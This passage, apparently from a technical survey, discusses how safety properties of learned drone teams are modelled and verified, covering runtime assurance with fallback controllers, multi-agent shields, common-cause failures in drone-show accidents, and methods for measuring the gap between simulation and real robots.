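Wind can be modelled as a bounded disturbance. In the earlier example, two drones fly straight at each other and hover once the gap g is 0.8 m or less. If gusts can push each drone towards the other at up to 0.05 m/s, the gap shrinks by up to 0.01 m per step even while they hover, and after 31 steps they can collide. If the network instead sets the speed to v = g − 0.8 even when this is negative, the drones back away from each other when the gap is below 0.8 m. In the worst wind the next gap is 0.8g + 0.15, which is at least 0.55 m for every gap of 0.5 m or more, so the property holds again. The proof depends on the 0.05 m/s limit, which somebody has to measure in the hall.

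A model of the team can represent message loss with probabilities or assume the worst case. Suppose each drone sends its position every 0.1 s and one message in ten is lost, independently of the others. Each link then loses three messages in a row about five times in a ten-minute flight. A pillar between two drones can block 20 in a row, but under this model the probability of losing any given 20 messages is 10^−20. A Markov chain that switches the link between clear and blocked represents such interruptions better. A worst-case model drops the probabilities and allows any pattern of losses within a limit, for example at most 20 in a row. During those two seconds, a teammate flying at 1 m/s can move up to 2 m from its last reported position. Either model must also specify what the policy network receives in place of a missing message, such as zeros or the last message that arrived, because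 this input affects its action.

A failed robot becomes an obstacle to the others. If its motors stop, it falls and stays where it lands, so the model must include a fixed obstacle at an unknown place. Dong and colleagues' one successful proof, in which the second robot stands still, is in effect a check of this case. If its flight computer freezes, the robot may carry on with its last command, so the model must include a moving obstacle with a speed limit, which is much more dangerous. The two example drones, as originally trained, can only fly forward or hover, so neither can back away. If drone B's computer freezes while B is flying toward A at 1 m/s, A stops when the gap is 0.8 m and B hits it 0.3 s later.

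An unknown layout is harder to model because it involves many numbers. If five fallen pipes can each lie in any of 100 floor cells, with at most one pipe per cell, there are about 75 million layouts, and a simulation can only sample them. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, treats the whole map as a variable. Its model describes a drone's step-by-step motion, its battery, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. A solver searches for any permitted map and flight that leave the drone unable to recover safely. If it finds one, engineers get the map and flight path as a counterexample. If none exists, the mission is safe in the model on every permitted map, up to the stated number of steps.

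The study covers one drone with a fixed mission plan and no learned policy. Adding a learned policy would put a copy of its network into the constraints for every step, and such copies made long runs slow for Amir and colleagues. The result also depends on which maps the engineers permit. The proof does not cover maps with a sixth pipe, and if the limits allow pipes to block the only exit, the solver will find that layout and report a failed mission.

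Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, give each possible obstacle a probability instead. Their missions can involve several robots running hand-designed behaviours. The method tracks the missions where an obstacle is present separately from those where it is absent. To see why this matters, suppose a doorway is blocked 30% of the time, and a mission takes 60 seconds if it is clear and 100 seconds if it is blocked. The average is 72 seconds, which is within a 90-second limit, but 30% of missions exceed the limit.

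### Switching to a simpler controller in time

Runtime assurance leaves the learned policy in control only while a much simpler fallback controller could still bring the team to safety. At every step, a monitor reads the estimated positions and speeds, and a switching rule hands control to the fallback if they cross a threshold. In the hall, the fallback could simply brake the drone to a hover.

The proof has to show that the fallback controller always takes over early enough to prevent a collision. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting there, prevents every collision. The team must start in a recoverable state, and the switching rule may leave the learned policy in control for another step only if every possible next state is also recoverable, whatever the network outputs. By induction, the team is in a recoverable state at every step. The proof doesn't depend on the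 network's parameters, so it works for networks of any size, even ones that keep learning during the mission.

For the drones in the hall, the threshold follows from the stopping distance. Suppose each drone can always brake at 2 m/s² and a brake command takes 0.1 s to act. If the monitor finds nothing wrong now, its next check comes 0.1 s later, so a drone at 1 m/s can cover 0.2 m before it starts to slow down. Braking takes another

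v²/(2a) = 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m

That makes 0.45 m per drone, or 0.9 m for two drones that meet head-on. Adding the collision distance of 0.5 m and a position error of 0.05 m for each drone gives 1.5 m, so the drones must brake whenever the estimated gap is smaller than that.

The same threshold works for three drones at once because each stops within 0.45 m of its position at the last check, whatever direction it was flying. No drone has to dodge another, so none swerves into the third.

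Slower drones need a gap of less than 1.5 m, but using their current speeds in the formula could make the gap too small. At 0.5 m/s, the formula gives a threshold of 0.93 m. But the network could command full acceleration during the 0.2 s before the brakes act. If that acceleration is also 2 m/s², the drones reach 0.9 m/s and need a threshold of 1.29 m.

Barrier functions can also be used to decide when to switch controllers, so that the fallback takes over before the function reaches zero. ReBAR's online check is fast enough to serve as a monitor, but in its basic form it covers only the next step, so its warning comes too late for drones that need time to brake.

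The 1.5 m threshold depends on each drone knowing where the others are now. If the last message from A is 0.3 s old, A may have moved 0.3 m, so B's threshold rises to 1.8 m. After two seconds without a message, the threshold is 3.5 m, and in a small hall B has to stop and hover. If A still receives B's messages, A's own monitor keeps it clear of B. If the link fails in both directions, A has to stop too. The proof therefore holds only if both drones follow the same rule for missing messages, and it doesn't cover a drone whose monitor has failed along with its radio.

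### A planner with stated assumptions

Hovering offers little protection when something else is moving in the hall. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a planner that lets a single drone avoid moving obstacles without a map. It does not use a learned policy. An optimiser computes a path in several pieces, usually five, and starts again as soon as it finishes. On the real drone, each round took about 18 to 36 milliseconds.

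The planner reserves a box around each moving obstacle and keeps the drone out of it. The box grows with time, because the obstacle could go anywhere at up to its assumed top speed. For piece n of the path, half the width of the box is

half the obstacle's width + top speed × n × duration of one piece + ε + half the drone's width

where ε allows for errors in position. In the flight tests, the assumed top speed was 0.6 m/s, ε was 0.3 m and the drone's radius was 0.45 m. For an obstacle 0.5 m wide and pieces of half a second (both invented), this comes to 1.3 m for the first piece and 2.5 m for the fifth. A planner that ignored the timing would have to stay 2.5 m away from the beginning, which could close off a corridor that the drone has time to pass through.

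Kondo and colleagues prove that each path is free of collisions for its full duration, including the moments between time steps. The proof rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the hall |
|---|---|
| No obstacle exceeds its assumed top speed | A pipe falls from the ceiling |
| The error in an obstacle's estimated position is at most ε | Dust covers the camera |
| No obstacle is larger than estimated | The drone's sensors detect only the near end of a long pipe |
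| The drone follows its path exactly | A gust pushes it sideways |
| Every moving obstacle that the drone isn't tracking is in space it hasn't observed | A cable that the drone has mapped as fixed starts to swing |

The ε margin can absorb errors in position, size and path following, as long as they add up to less than ε. The last assumption is harder to protect. In one flight, the drone did not start tracking a moving obstacle until 1.2 seconds before their closest approach. Over the next 2.5 seconds, the planner failed to find a new path in 78% of its attempts, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. The drone didn't hit anything, but it came closer to an obstacle than in any other flight.

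SANDO completed every run in the simulated forests and in the simulations that supplied the true positions of moving obstacles. When it relied on simulated sensors, it had collisions, mostly because it detected obstacles late. The real drone made six flights among fixed obstacles and twelve among moving ones without a collision. The twelve flights among moving obstacles give 95% confidence that fewer than about 22% of similar flights would end in a collision.

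The guarantee also ends with the current path. Each path finishes with the drone at rest, and if the planner finds no new one, the drone hovers there, where an obstacle can reach it. Kondo and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps a drone safe indefinitely by letting it fly away from obstacles, but this requires open space and a drone faster than anything around it. A drone in the hall lacks open space, and its teammates fly as fast as it does.

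A planner like this could serve as the fallback controller for a learned policy. In a team, it would have to treat every teammate as an obstacle that might move at 1 m/s in any direction. After two seconds, each teammate's box would grow by 2 m on every side, which would probably leave no path through a crowded hall. If the drones shared their planned paths, the boxes could be much smaller, but the guarantee would depend on the radio working.

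### Shields for teams

A shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe, without taking over the flight. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) used shields on teams that were still learning, a stage when robots try many bad actions.

They compute the shield by solving a game between the team and its environment. The team wins if it avoids unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The solver finds all the states from which the team can win, and the shield permits only actions that keep the team in those states. In one of their examples, two robots stand next to each other in a row of cells. The shield stops either robot from moving into the other's cell. It also stops them from swapping cells, which Farooq and Iqbal's property did not count as a collision. The shield replaces the blocked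 actions with safe ones, changing the actions of as few robots as possible.

The solver doesn't need a detailed model of the world. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough for a disaster site. But as with Riley and colleagues' plans, the guarantee covers only dangers in the model, so it wouldn't cover rubble that fell after the images were taken.

A centralised shield checks all the robots' actions together. With five possible actions each, two robots have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have almost 10 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute centralised shields for more than two robots on their grid maps. The shield must also receive every robot's state and send back corrected actions before any robot moves, so the whole team depends on one computer and its radio links.

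Factored shields divide the map into blocks, such as 3 × 3 cells, with one shield for each block. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it; otherwise it stays where it is. The work for each shield depends on how many robots it can handle at once, not on the size of the whole team.

In a decentralised version, robots check their own actions or coordinate only with nearby ones. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes an intermediate form called dynamic shields, in which robots' shields merge when the robots come close to each other. This reduces communication, but the robots must still exchange messages exactly when they are close enough to collide.

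Without communication, local shields can approve moves that seem safe separately but together cause a collision. Suppose drone A is in cell 2 of a corridor, drone B is in cell 4, and both want to enter cell 3. The cell is empty, so each shield could approve the move, and the drones would collide. If each shield assumes the worst about the other drone, the shields could keep both drones out of cell 3 forever. A fixed right of way solves this problem by letting A enter and making B wait. A's shield can then assume that B waits, because B's shield guarantees it. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that other researchers had applied it to multi-agent systems but not yet to shields.

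The main experiments of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used two simulated robots on four grid maps. Each robot received a reward of 100 for reaching its target and lost 30 for colliding with the other robot. The table gives averages over ten training runs:

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a centralised shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
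| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The robots had no collisions under either type of shield. The centralised shield improved the reward on three of the four maps, perhaps because removing bad actions made learning more stable. Factored shields hurt performance more, since robots can lose time at the borders between blocks. On the Pentagon map, robots with factored shields took about 20% more steps than robots without shields, and on the MIT map they received about half the reward they received with a centralised shield.

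Larger collision penalties were a poor substitute for a shield. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried them with a simpler learning algorithm, the robots still collided sometimes, and on two maps they stopped trying to reach their targets.

Tests with four robots used neural networks and factored shields. Unshielded robots collided 207 times during 20,000 training episodes in one layout and 14,419 times in a more crowded one. Shielded robots never collided in either layout, although they earned less reward in the crowded one.

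The zeros follow from the proof because the simulated robots behave exactly as they do in the shield's model, including stopping at once when they receive the command "stay". A drone flying at 1 m/s needs a quarter of a metre to brake, so its shield would have to include speed in the state and intervene earlier. A shield also can't make a drone with a failed motor hold its position.

### When one robot's safe action endangers another

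Landing is usually a reasonable response to a fault for a single drone in an empty hall, but in a team the drone may descend onto a teammate. Landing from 3 m at 0.5 m/s takes six seconds, so the others must stay out of the column below for 60 steps. They need to know about the landing, but if a radio fault caused it, the same fault may block the warning. One remedy is to forbid drones from ever flying beneath one another, and the pairwise checks could include this rule. The other drones must also avoid landing in the same place.

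Hovering can also cause a deadlock, even if the learned policies alone would not. Suppose A and B brake to a hover 0.9 m apart. The monitors return control to the learned policies only when the estimated gap is at least 1.5 m, but the gap never grows while both drones hover. In a narrow passage they also block C, which may be carrying the only working radio link to the operators.

To end such a deadlock, the fallback needs a second stage that moves the drones apart. In a simple version, each drone has a number. The lowest-numbered drone holds its position, and the others retreat one at a time along the paths they came by. The drones must agree on the order even when messages get lost, so it is best to set the order before take-off. Each retreat also needs a collision check, because C may have moved into the space behind B. The guarantee that the drones always get out is a liveness property,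 and none of the experiments on switching controllers or shields described here established it for a team of drones.

### When the same fault hits every drone

A single fault that disables every robot, called a common-cause failure, can be a much greater risk to a team than independent failures. If each of three drones independently has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Adding a 0.1% chance of a fault that disables all of them, such as radio interference, raises the chance of losing the whole team to about one in a thousand, and making the individual drones more reliable hardly changes it. Learned teams have an additional common cause when every robot runs a copy of the same network, because an input that leads to a bad action in one robot leads to the same action in the others.

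On 25 May 2026, a display of about 1,000 drones at Sydney's Vivid festival broke up over Cockle Bay. According to DroneXL (2026), 83 drones fell into the water and six onto the boardwalk, without injuring anyone. If each drone had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, only about one would have come down. The operator, Skymagic, blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment occurring after take-off", which it said had made the drones' positions inaccurate and triggered automatic landings. In a statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, Skymagic said its pilots first ordered the fleet to hover, then brought the unaffected drones home.

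This is the operator's account, not an official finding. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) was still collecting evidence at the end of May and expected to publish its report in the last quarter of 2026. It classified the accident partly as a data-link event, which fits the operator's explanation but does not confirm it. None of these accounts mentions learned policies, and display drones normally follow preprogrammed routes. The case is relevant because a team using learned policies would be exposed to the same kind of fault if it depended on the same radio environment.

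Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, two robotics professors writing in ScienceAlert, argue that an aircraft should plan for an emergency landing throughout its flight. For a team, this would mean that every drone always has a landing place within reach and that no two drones share one.

Investigators have finished their work on a similar accident in Melbourne, where 427 of 500 display drones ended up in the harbour on 14 July 2023. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) attributes the loss to wind. The drones could handle winds of up to 8 m/s but met more than twice that over the water. They had no sensors for avoiding one another and relied on each drone being in the right place at the right time, about 1.5 m from its neighbours. Once the wind pushed them off course, they began to collide.

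Each part of a runtime assurance system had a counterpart in this accident, and each was inadequate. The ground computer displayed the wind speed but gave no alarm, and the pilot didn't know the figure was there. The pilot therefore had to decide whether to stop the show. The first 45 drones were out of position about 15 seconds after take-off began, but a command to hold position took more than another minute to reach the fleet. By then, the wind was too strong for that fallback to work. Within about a minute, the computer had lost contact with almost 400 drones.

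The wind therefore disabled both the normal flight plan and the fallback at once. Before relying on a fallback controller, engineers need to check that it still works under each fault that would trigger it. In the hall, a controller that brakes to a hover needs to know the drone's position, so it is a poor fallback when the drone loses its position estimate. A controlled descent using only a height sensor might then be better, provided that nothing is underneath.

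### What a monitor cannot detect

Monitors react only to what sensors measure. In Melbourne, the crew measured the wind at ground level before take-off and found it within the limit, but did not measure it at the altitude of the show. A monitor given the same readings would have allowed the launch. In the contaminated hall, a drone may have no sensor that can detect a thin wire across a doorway or a ceiling panel about to fall, and a better switching rule would not help.

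A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the policy. In the earlier example with dirty cameras, it may leave the learned policies in control when the true gap is only 1.1 m. The drones need 0.9 m to stop, so only 0.2 m may remain, which counts as a collision. A different kind of sensor could expose the error. For example, the drones could measure the distance between them by radio and compare it with the camera estimate.

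Setting the monitor to react to smaller discrepancies causes more false alarms. At ten checks per second, it makes 6,000 checks in a ten-minute flight. If one check in a thousand raises a false alarm, each drone stops about six times per flight, and every stop in a narrow passage can start a deadlock.

A monitor cannot check some assumptions by watching a drone cruise. The 1.5 m threshold depends on each drone braking at 2 m/s², and a weak battery or worn motor might halve that. Each drone would then need 0.5 m to stop instead of 0.25 m, which would use up the 0.5 m meant to remain between them. The monitor would detect the problem only after ordering the stop, so engineers have to measure the real drones' braking before the mission.

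## Do properties proved in a model hold on the real robots?

A property proved in a model holds on the real robots if the model allows everything that the real robots can do. A worn motor that halves a drone's braking power breaks this condition unless the model allows for it. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a team behaves in the model or simulator and how it behaves in the world. Engineers can measure this gap and widen the model to include it. However, most measurements so far are of single robots in laboratories, and a measurement supports a guarantee only for conditions like those in which it was taken.

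### Where the gap comes from

One source of mismatch between the model and the real robots is how the robots move. The model of the drones in the contaminated hall uses one top speed and one braking rate, but the real values change with the battery, the payload and the temperature. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) also mentions dead-band, where a motor does not respond to very small commands. A drone that should back away at 0.03 m/s may then stay where it is.

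Drones also disturb one another through the air. A hovering drone pushes air downwards, and a drone passing underneath can lose height in this stream. The effect depends on where both drones are, so flight tests with one drone never show it, and a simulator that models each drone's motion separately leaves it out.

Delay can make a safe policy unsafe. In the earlier example, two drones fly straight at each other from 1.8 m apart and slow down as the gap approaches 0.8 m. If their readings are 0.3 s old, they overshoot and stop 0.59 m apart. If the readings are 0.4 s old, the drones collide after 0.8 s. The earlier proof that they never collide is correct, but it assumes fresh readings. The underwater pipe-inspection robot that Farrell and colleagues describe has a similar problem, because it receives new information only at a limited rate.

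Simulated cameras and laser scanners usually produce cleaner readings than real ones, which are affected by glare, wet concrete and dust. Simulated radio links often deliver every message on time. Some situations also never occur in training. If the drones never encountered a half-open door in the simulator, their networks will still output an action when they encounter one in the hall, and measuring the motors or sensors can't show whether that action is a good one.

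A robot's success at its task does not show that the gap between the model and the real robot is harmless. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robots that handle objects, warns that a robot may still avoid collisions on real hardware but lose its margin for recovery, or that its safety system may step in too late.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the model and the real team start in the same state. Let e(t) be the largest distance, after t steps, between any drone's real position and its position in the model. Even from the correct state, the model's prediction for one step can be wrong by up to w. The closed loop also reacts to errors that already exist, because a drone that is 0.1 m from its predicted position gets different readings and may take a different action. If one step of the joint closed loop stretches differences by at most a factor L, then

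e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + w

Since e(0) = 0, the error is at most w after one step, w + L·w after two and w + L·w + L²·w after three. After T steps,

e(T) ≤ w·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = w·(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

or T·w if L = 1. Two drones can each be off by this much towards each other, so the model must show a separation of at least 0.5 m + 2·e(T) to guarantee a real distance of 0.5 m. The table uses w = 0.01 m, which corresponds to an error of 0.1 m/s in a drone's speed, and steps of 0.1 s.

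| L | Error per drone after 20 steps | Separation needed in the model | Error per drone after 50 steps | Separation needed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 m | 0.68 m | 0.10 m | 0.70 m |
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.90 m | 0.50 m | 1.50 m |
| 1.1 | 0.57 m | 1.65 m | 11.6 m | 23.8 m |

The last row becomes meaningless within five seconds. A real drone and its copy in the model both fly at up to 1 m/s, so they can't be more than 10 m apart by then, however inaccurate the model is.

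The value of L depends on the policy. When the two example drones hover below 0.8 m, nothing corrects an error in the gap, so L = 1 and errors accumulate. With the policy that backs away at short range, each step shrinks any difference in the gap by a fifth, so L = 0.8. If the model is wrong by 0.01 m per drone, or 0.02 m for the gap, the error in the gap never exceeds 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.10 m. A policy that corrects deviations is therefore much easier to transfer to real robots.

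Learned policies can behave much worse than the case in the last row. If a drone passes an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from another a centimetre away, the gap between the two paths soon grows to a metre. A policy that picks one action from a list has no finite L near the points where it switches actions. Engineers can then add w to the model as a disturbance and prove the property for every error up to that size, as Zhou and colleagues did with the margin in their rate conditions. Either way, they need a reliable value for w.

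### What trials without a failure can show

Testing the real team in flight does not require an accurate model. If the team fails with probability p on each mission, the probability that N independent missions all succeed is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1% and N = 300, this is 4.9%, so 300 missions without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 missions without a failure. At ten minutes per mission, 300 missions take 50 hours of flight and 30,000 take 5,000 hours.

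These numbers assume that no mission fails. If one does and the engineers leave the policy unchanged, they need about 473 missions instead of 300 to support the same 1% claim. If they retrain the policy to fix the fault, they must start counting again because the policy is new.

As with simulated missions, the trials must also be independent and resemble the real missions. Suppose the engineers fly ten missions a day for 30 days, and whether a mission succeeds depends mainly on that day's humidity. The 300 missions then amount to 30 independent trials, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

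Hazardous sites make it especially hard to meet the second requirement. Nobody will fly 300 trial missions in a contaminated hall, so the trials take place in a mock-up. Suppose the team fails in 1% of missions in the mock-up, which has no thick dust. If 5% of real missions stir up thick dust and the team fails in half of those, its real failure rate is about 3.5%. Conditions also change from mission to mission as cameras degrade and fallen drones become obstacles.

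### Measuring the gap with paired runs

The same formula can supply a value for w. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap between model and robot for a four-legged robot and for the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. They modelled each robot as a unicycle, which drives forwards or backwards and turns. They sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state one model step later with the model's prediction. They took the largest difference in N such comparisons as their estimate of the gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the difference in a new comparison of the same kind is no larger than this estimate with probability at least 1 − ε.

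They used 600 comparisons for the Robotarium, which give a probability of 99.5% at 95% confidence, and 100 for the legged robot, which give 97%. They then tested controllers in simulation, adding random errors up to the measured size to the model, and accepted a controller once random scenarios supported a success rate of at least 99% at 95% confidence. On hardware, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the legged robot. Those runs alone support only the claim that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%, so most of the evidence has to come from the measured gap.

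However, the measured gap covers only a single step, and a run in the simulated tests could last 200. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, 63% of 200-step runs will have at least one step that exceeds it. Reducing that share of runs to below 1% takes about 60,000 comparisons instead of 600. One error outside the bound may not cause a collision, but the guarantee no longer covers the run. The steps in a mission also differ from the randomly commanded steps used in the measurements.

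Repeated testing weakens the simulated part too. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten controllers for each robot. If ten bad controllers each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. They also ran each final controller through another 20,000 simulated scenarios, which makes it unlikely that they accepted a bad one.

Of the studies that measure the gap, these experiments come closest to a team trial. The Robotarium runs included three other moving robots, but the controller under test steered only one and was not a learned policy. A gap measured in one environment also may not apply in another. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that its measurements could be used to distinguish between environments.

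A single number for the gap is often too pessimistic, because a model may be accurate at low speed and poor in sharp turns. Sangeerth and colleagues compute a gap that depends on the robot's state and command. In 1,000 simulated runs of a TurtleBot, a controller based on their earlier method collided 44 times because the method ignored random variation in the simulator. The new method repeats each measurement 1,000 times to average out this variation, and the robot never collided in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

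The stated guarantee, which holds with about 96% probability, is weaker than that result. It covers the average path, which can be safe even if individual runs hit obstacles on either side. The printed bound also allows an error of about 0.11 m in each direction per 0.01 s step, but the robot can move only 0.01 m in that time. No controller could correct errors that large, so either a printed figure is wrong or the controller used longer steps than the paper states. The study measures the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, and leaves the gap between the simulator and real robots to future work.

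### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can bound the error over a whole mission without a value for L. Suppose engineers record 99 missions with the final policy and note, for each one, the largest distance between any drone's real and predicted positions. If the 95th smallest of these values is, say, 0.15 m, the error in a new mission stays within 0.15 m with probability at least 95%. For missions where it does, the drones must stay at least 0.80 m apart in the model to guarantee a real separation of 0.5 m.

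With n recorded missions and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 missions, and with 99 the bound is the largest error among them. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999. The guaranteed probability is an average over all the sets of missions the engineers might have recorded, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small.

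The method works for any network and any distribution of errors, but the new mission must be exchangeable with the 99 recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 100 missions is equally likely. Missions recorded in a mock-up are not exchangeable with a mission in the hall.

Most tests of this approach use simulated vehicles. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicts the chance that a vehicle steered by camera images will stay safe. It uses simulated cars and a simulated pole balanced on a cart, partly because real recordings rarely contain many safety violations. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) includes tests on simulated quadrotors in two and three dimensions. Each test involves only one vehicle, so the results don't account for errors that drones cause in one another, for example through airflow.

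### Does the model contain every recorded behaviour?

Conformance checking compares recordings of the real system with all the behaviors the model allows. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, used it to study how far results proved in a model transfer to a real robot. Which properties transfer depends on the kind of conformance used.

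Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define three:

| Kind | What the model must contain | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every measured output, at each moment taken separately | The system never produces an output that the model cannot reach |
| Trace conformance | Every measured sequence of outputs as a whole | Temporal-logic properties of the outputs |
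| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of outputs together with the states behind it | Properties of the states as well |

A recording can pass the reachset check but fail the trace check. Suppose a gust in the model pushes a drone 0.1 m to the left or right, and the drone then stays on that side. A real drone is recorded on the left at one step and on the right at the next. Both positions are in the model's reachable sets, so the recording passes the reachset check. But the model cannot produce this sequence, so the recording fails the trace check. A proof that the drone never enters a wall still carries over to the real drone, but a proof that it never changes sides does not.

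If a recorded run falls outside the behaviour the model allows, engineers can add uncertainty to the model. The method of Lützow and colleagues keeps the existing equations and adds ranges for the initial state, the inputs and the errors in the equations. An optimiser makes these ranges as small as possible while still covering every recorded run. Engineers must then prove the property for every value in those ranges, so one outlying measurement can make the proof much harder or impossible.

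A model that covers every recorded run may still not cover the next one, so Lützow and colleagues also derive a limit on the probability that a new run falls outside the model. They report that, in experiments on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot, their models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than a standard conformal method did, with sets of similar or smaller size. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, applied the reachset version to two real three-joint robots. Contact makes modelling harder because the equations of motion change abruptly when the robot touches something.

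Neither study involves a team, but Lützow and colleagues mention that engineers can combine reachset-conformant models of a system's parts into a conformant model of the whole. They could then record each drone separately instead of recording every possible arrangement of the team. Those recordings would have to include the effects of the other drones, such as the air they push down, or the combined model would omit those effects.

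### Testing a new policy on old records

A team that already has a safe policy can use records of its missions to judge a new policy before flying it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose such a test. It gives each recorded action a weight:

weight = probability that the new policy takes the action / probability that the old policy takes it

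The weights along a mission are multiplied together, so actions that the new policy would choose more often count for more. Applying these weights to the recorded costs, such as one point per collision, gives an estimate of the new policy's average cost. The new policy passes the test only if an upper confidence bound on this average is below a set limit.

The new policy learns in a simulator, but the guarantee holds however bad that simulator is. A bad simulator only produces policies that need more data to pass the test, or that never pass it. The method divides a fixed risk budget among the tests so that the guarantee covers any number of updates. In the simplest version, the first test gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the whole budget.

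Tangri and Calliess tried this on three simulated benchmarks with one agent each, and deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. The method is meant to keep the chance of ever deploying a policy with an excessive average cost to at most 10%, and it did so over 20 runs on each benchmark. On two of the benchmarks it was allowed 10 million steps of recorded data, which a team that acts every 0.1 s would need about 278 hours of flight to collect.

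Teams would probably need even more data because the weights also multiply across robots. If the new policy makes each drone 10% more likely to take each recorded action, the weight after 20 steps is 6.7 for one drone and about 300 for three. With weights this uneven, a few missions dominate the estimate. The guarantee also requires a known upper limit on the weights, independent missions, unchanging starting conditions and unchanging dynamics. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems in continuous use do not meet the last three requirements.

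*SPiDR* (2025) tries to keep the simulator's errors from causing harm by training the policy to avoid situations that the simulator predicts poorly. It varies the simulator's physics during training and adds a penalty where the variants disagree. Policies trained this way solved two tasks on real robots. According to Tangri and Calliess, the guarantee depends on the range of variation that the engineers assume, and the method does not test a particular policy in its actual environment.

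### Relying on fewer sensor readings

The gap between the model and the real robot is easier to control if the safety proof depends on only a few measurements. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) combines a learned policy with a verified shield that uses only laser scanner readings. Errors in the other inputs can then make the robot fail at its task, but they should not make it collide.

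In 18 runs on a real Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, the shielded policy succeeded 61.1% of the time and never collided. Without the shield, the success rate was the same, but 27.8% of runs ended in a collision. Success rates were lower than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to errors such as drift in the robot's estimated position. Eighteen runs without a collision suggest only that the collision rate is below about 15%, and the proof holds only if the scanner is properly calibrated. The trial also used only one robot, whereas a shield for a team would have to account for other robots moving while it computes.

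### Checking recorded behaviour over time

Operators and regulators often can't inspect a policy's network. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks only what the robot does. A regulator writes requirements in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measurements such as speed and distance. A program then gives each recorded run a robustness value, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. For the drones in the hall, the robustness of "always at least 0.5 m apart" would be the smallest gap during the flight minus 0.5 m.

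The regulator receives the average robustness, the worst value and the average among runs that violated the requirement. The designer uses this information to change the reward and retrain the policy. Sakano and colleagues tested this with a simulated kart in a racing game and a simulated TurtleBot3:

| Requirement | Runs that met it before retraining | Runs that met it after retraining |
|---|---|---|
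| The kart stays below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| If the kart leaves the track, it returns within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| In a sharp turn, the kart does not accelerate until the turn is nearly over | 87% | 95% |
| The TurtleBot ends any sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| The TurtleBot reaches its goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| If the TurtleBot comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it moves away within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

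The gains in the table average 39.5 percentage points. The paper reports 43.8, apparently because the caption for the TurtleBot's sharp turns gives a gain of 53 points instead of 27. The worst runs did not always improve when the average did. The worst violation of the rule about leaving the track was as severe after retraining as before.

The paper also claims a 27% improvement on a real TurtleBot3, but this matches the gain in simulation. The hardware test was a demonstration in a smaller area at half speed, and the paper doesn't report the number of trials. The robot took a smoother path than before retraining, although it turned more often than in the simulator.

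ROVER does not search for rare failures. If one run in a thousand violates a requirement, 100 runs have only about a 10% chance of including a violation. *pacSTL* (2025) adds statistical bounds to robustness values. In one of its examples, a simulated quadrotor has to stay between two heights and avoid moving fast and rotating fast at the same time. A direct calculation from 1,500 five-second flights, with another 1,500 for testing, gives a positive margin by which at least about 97.8% of flights in that simulator should meet the requirements.

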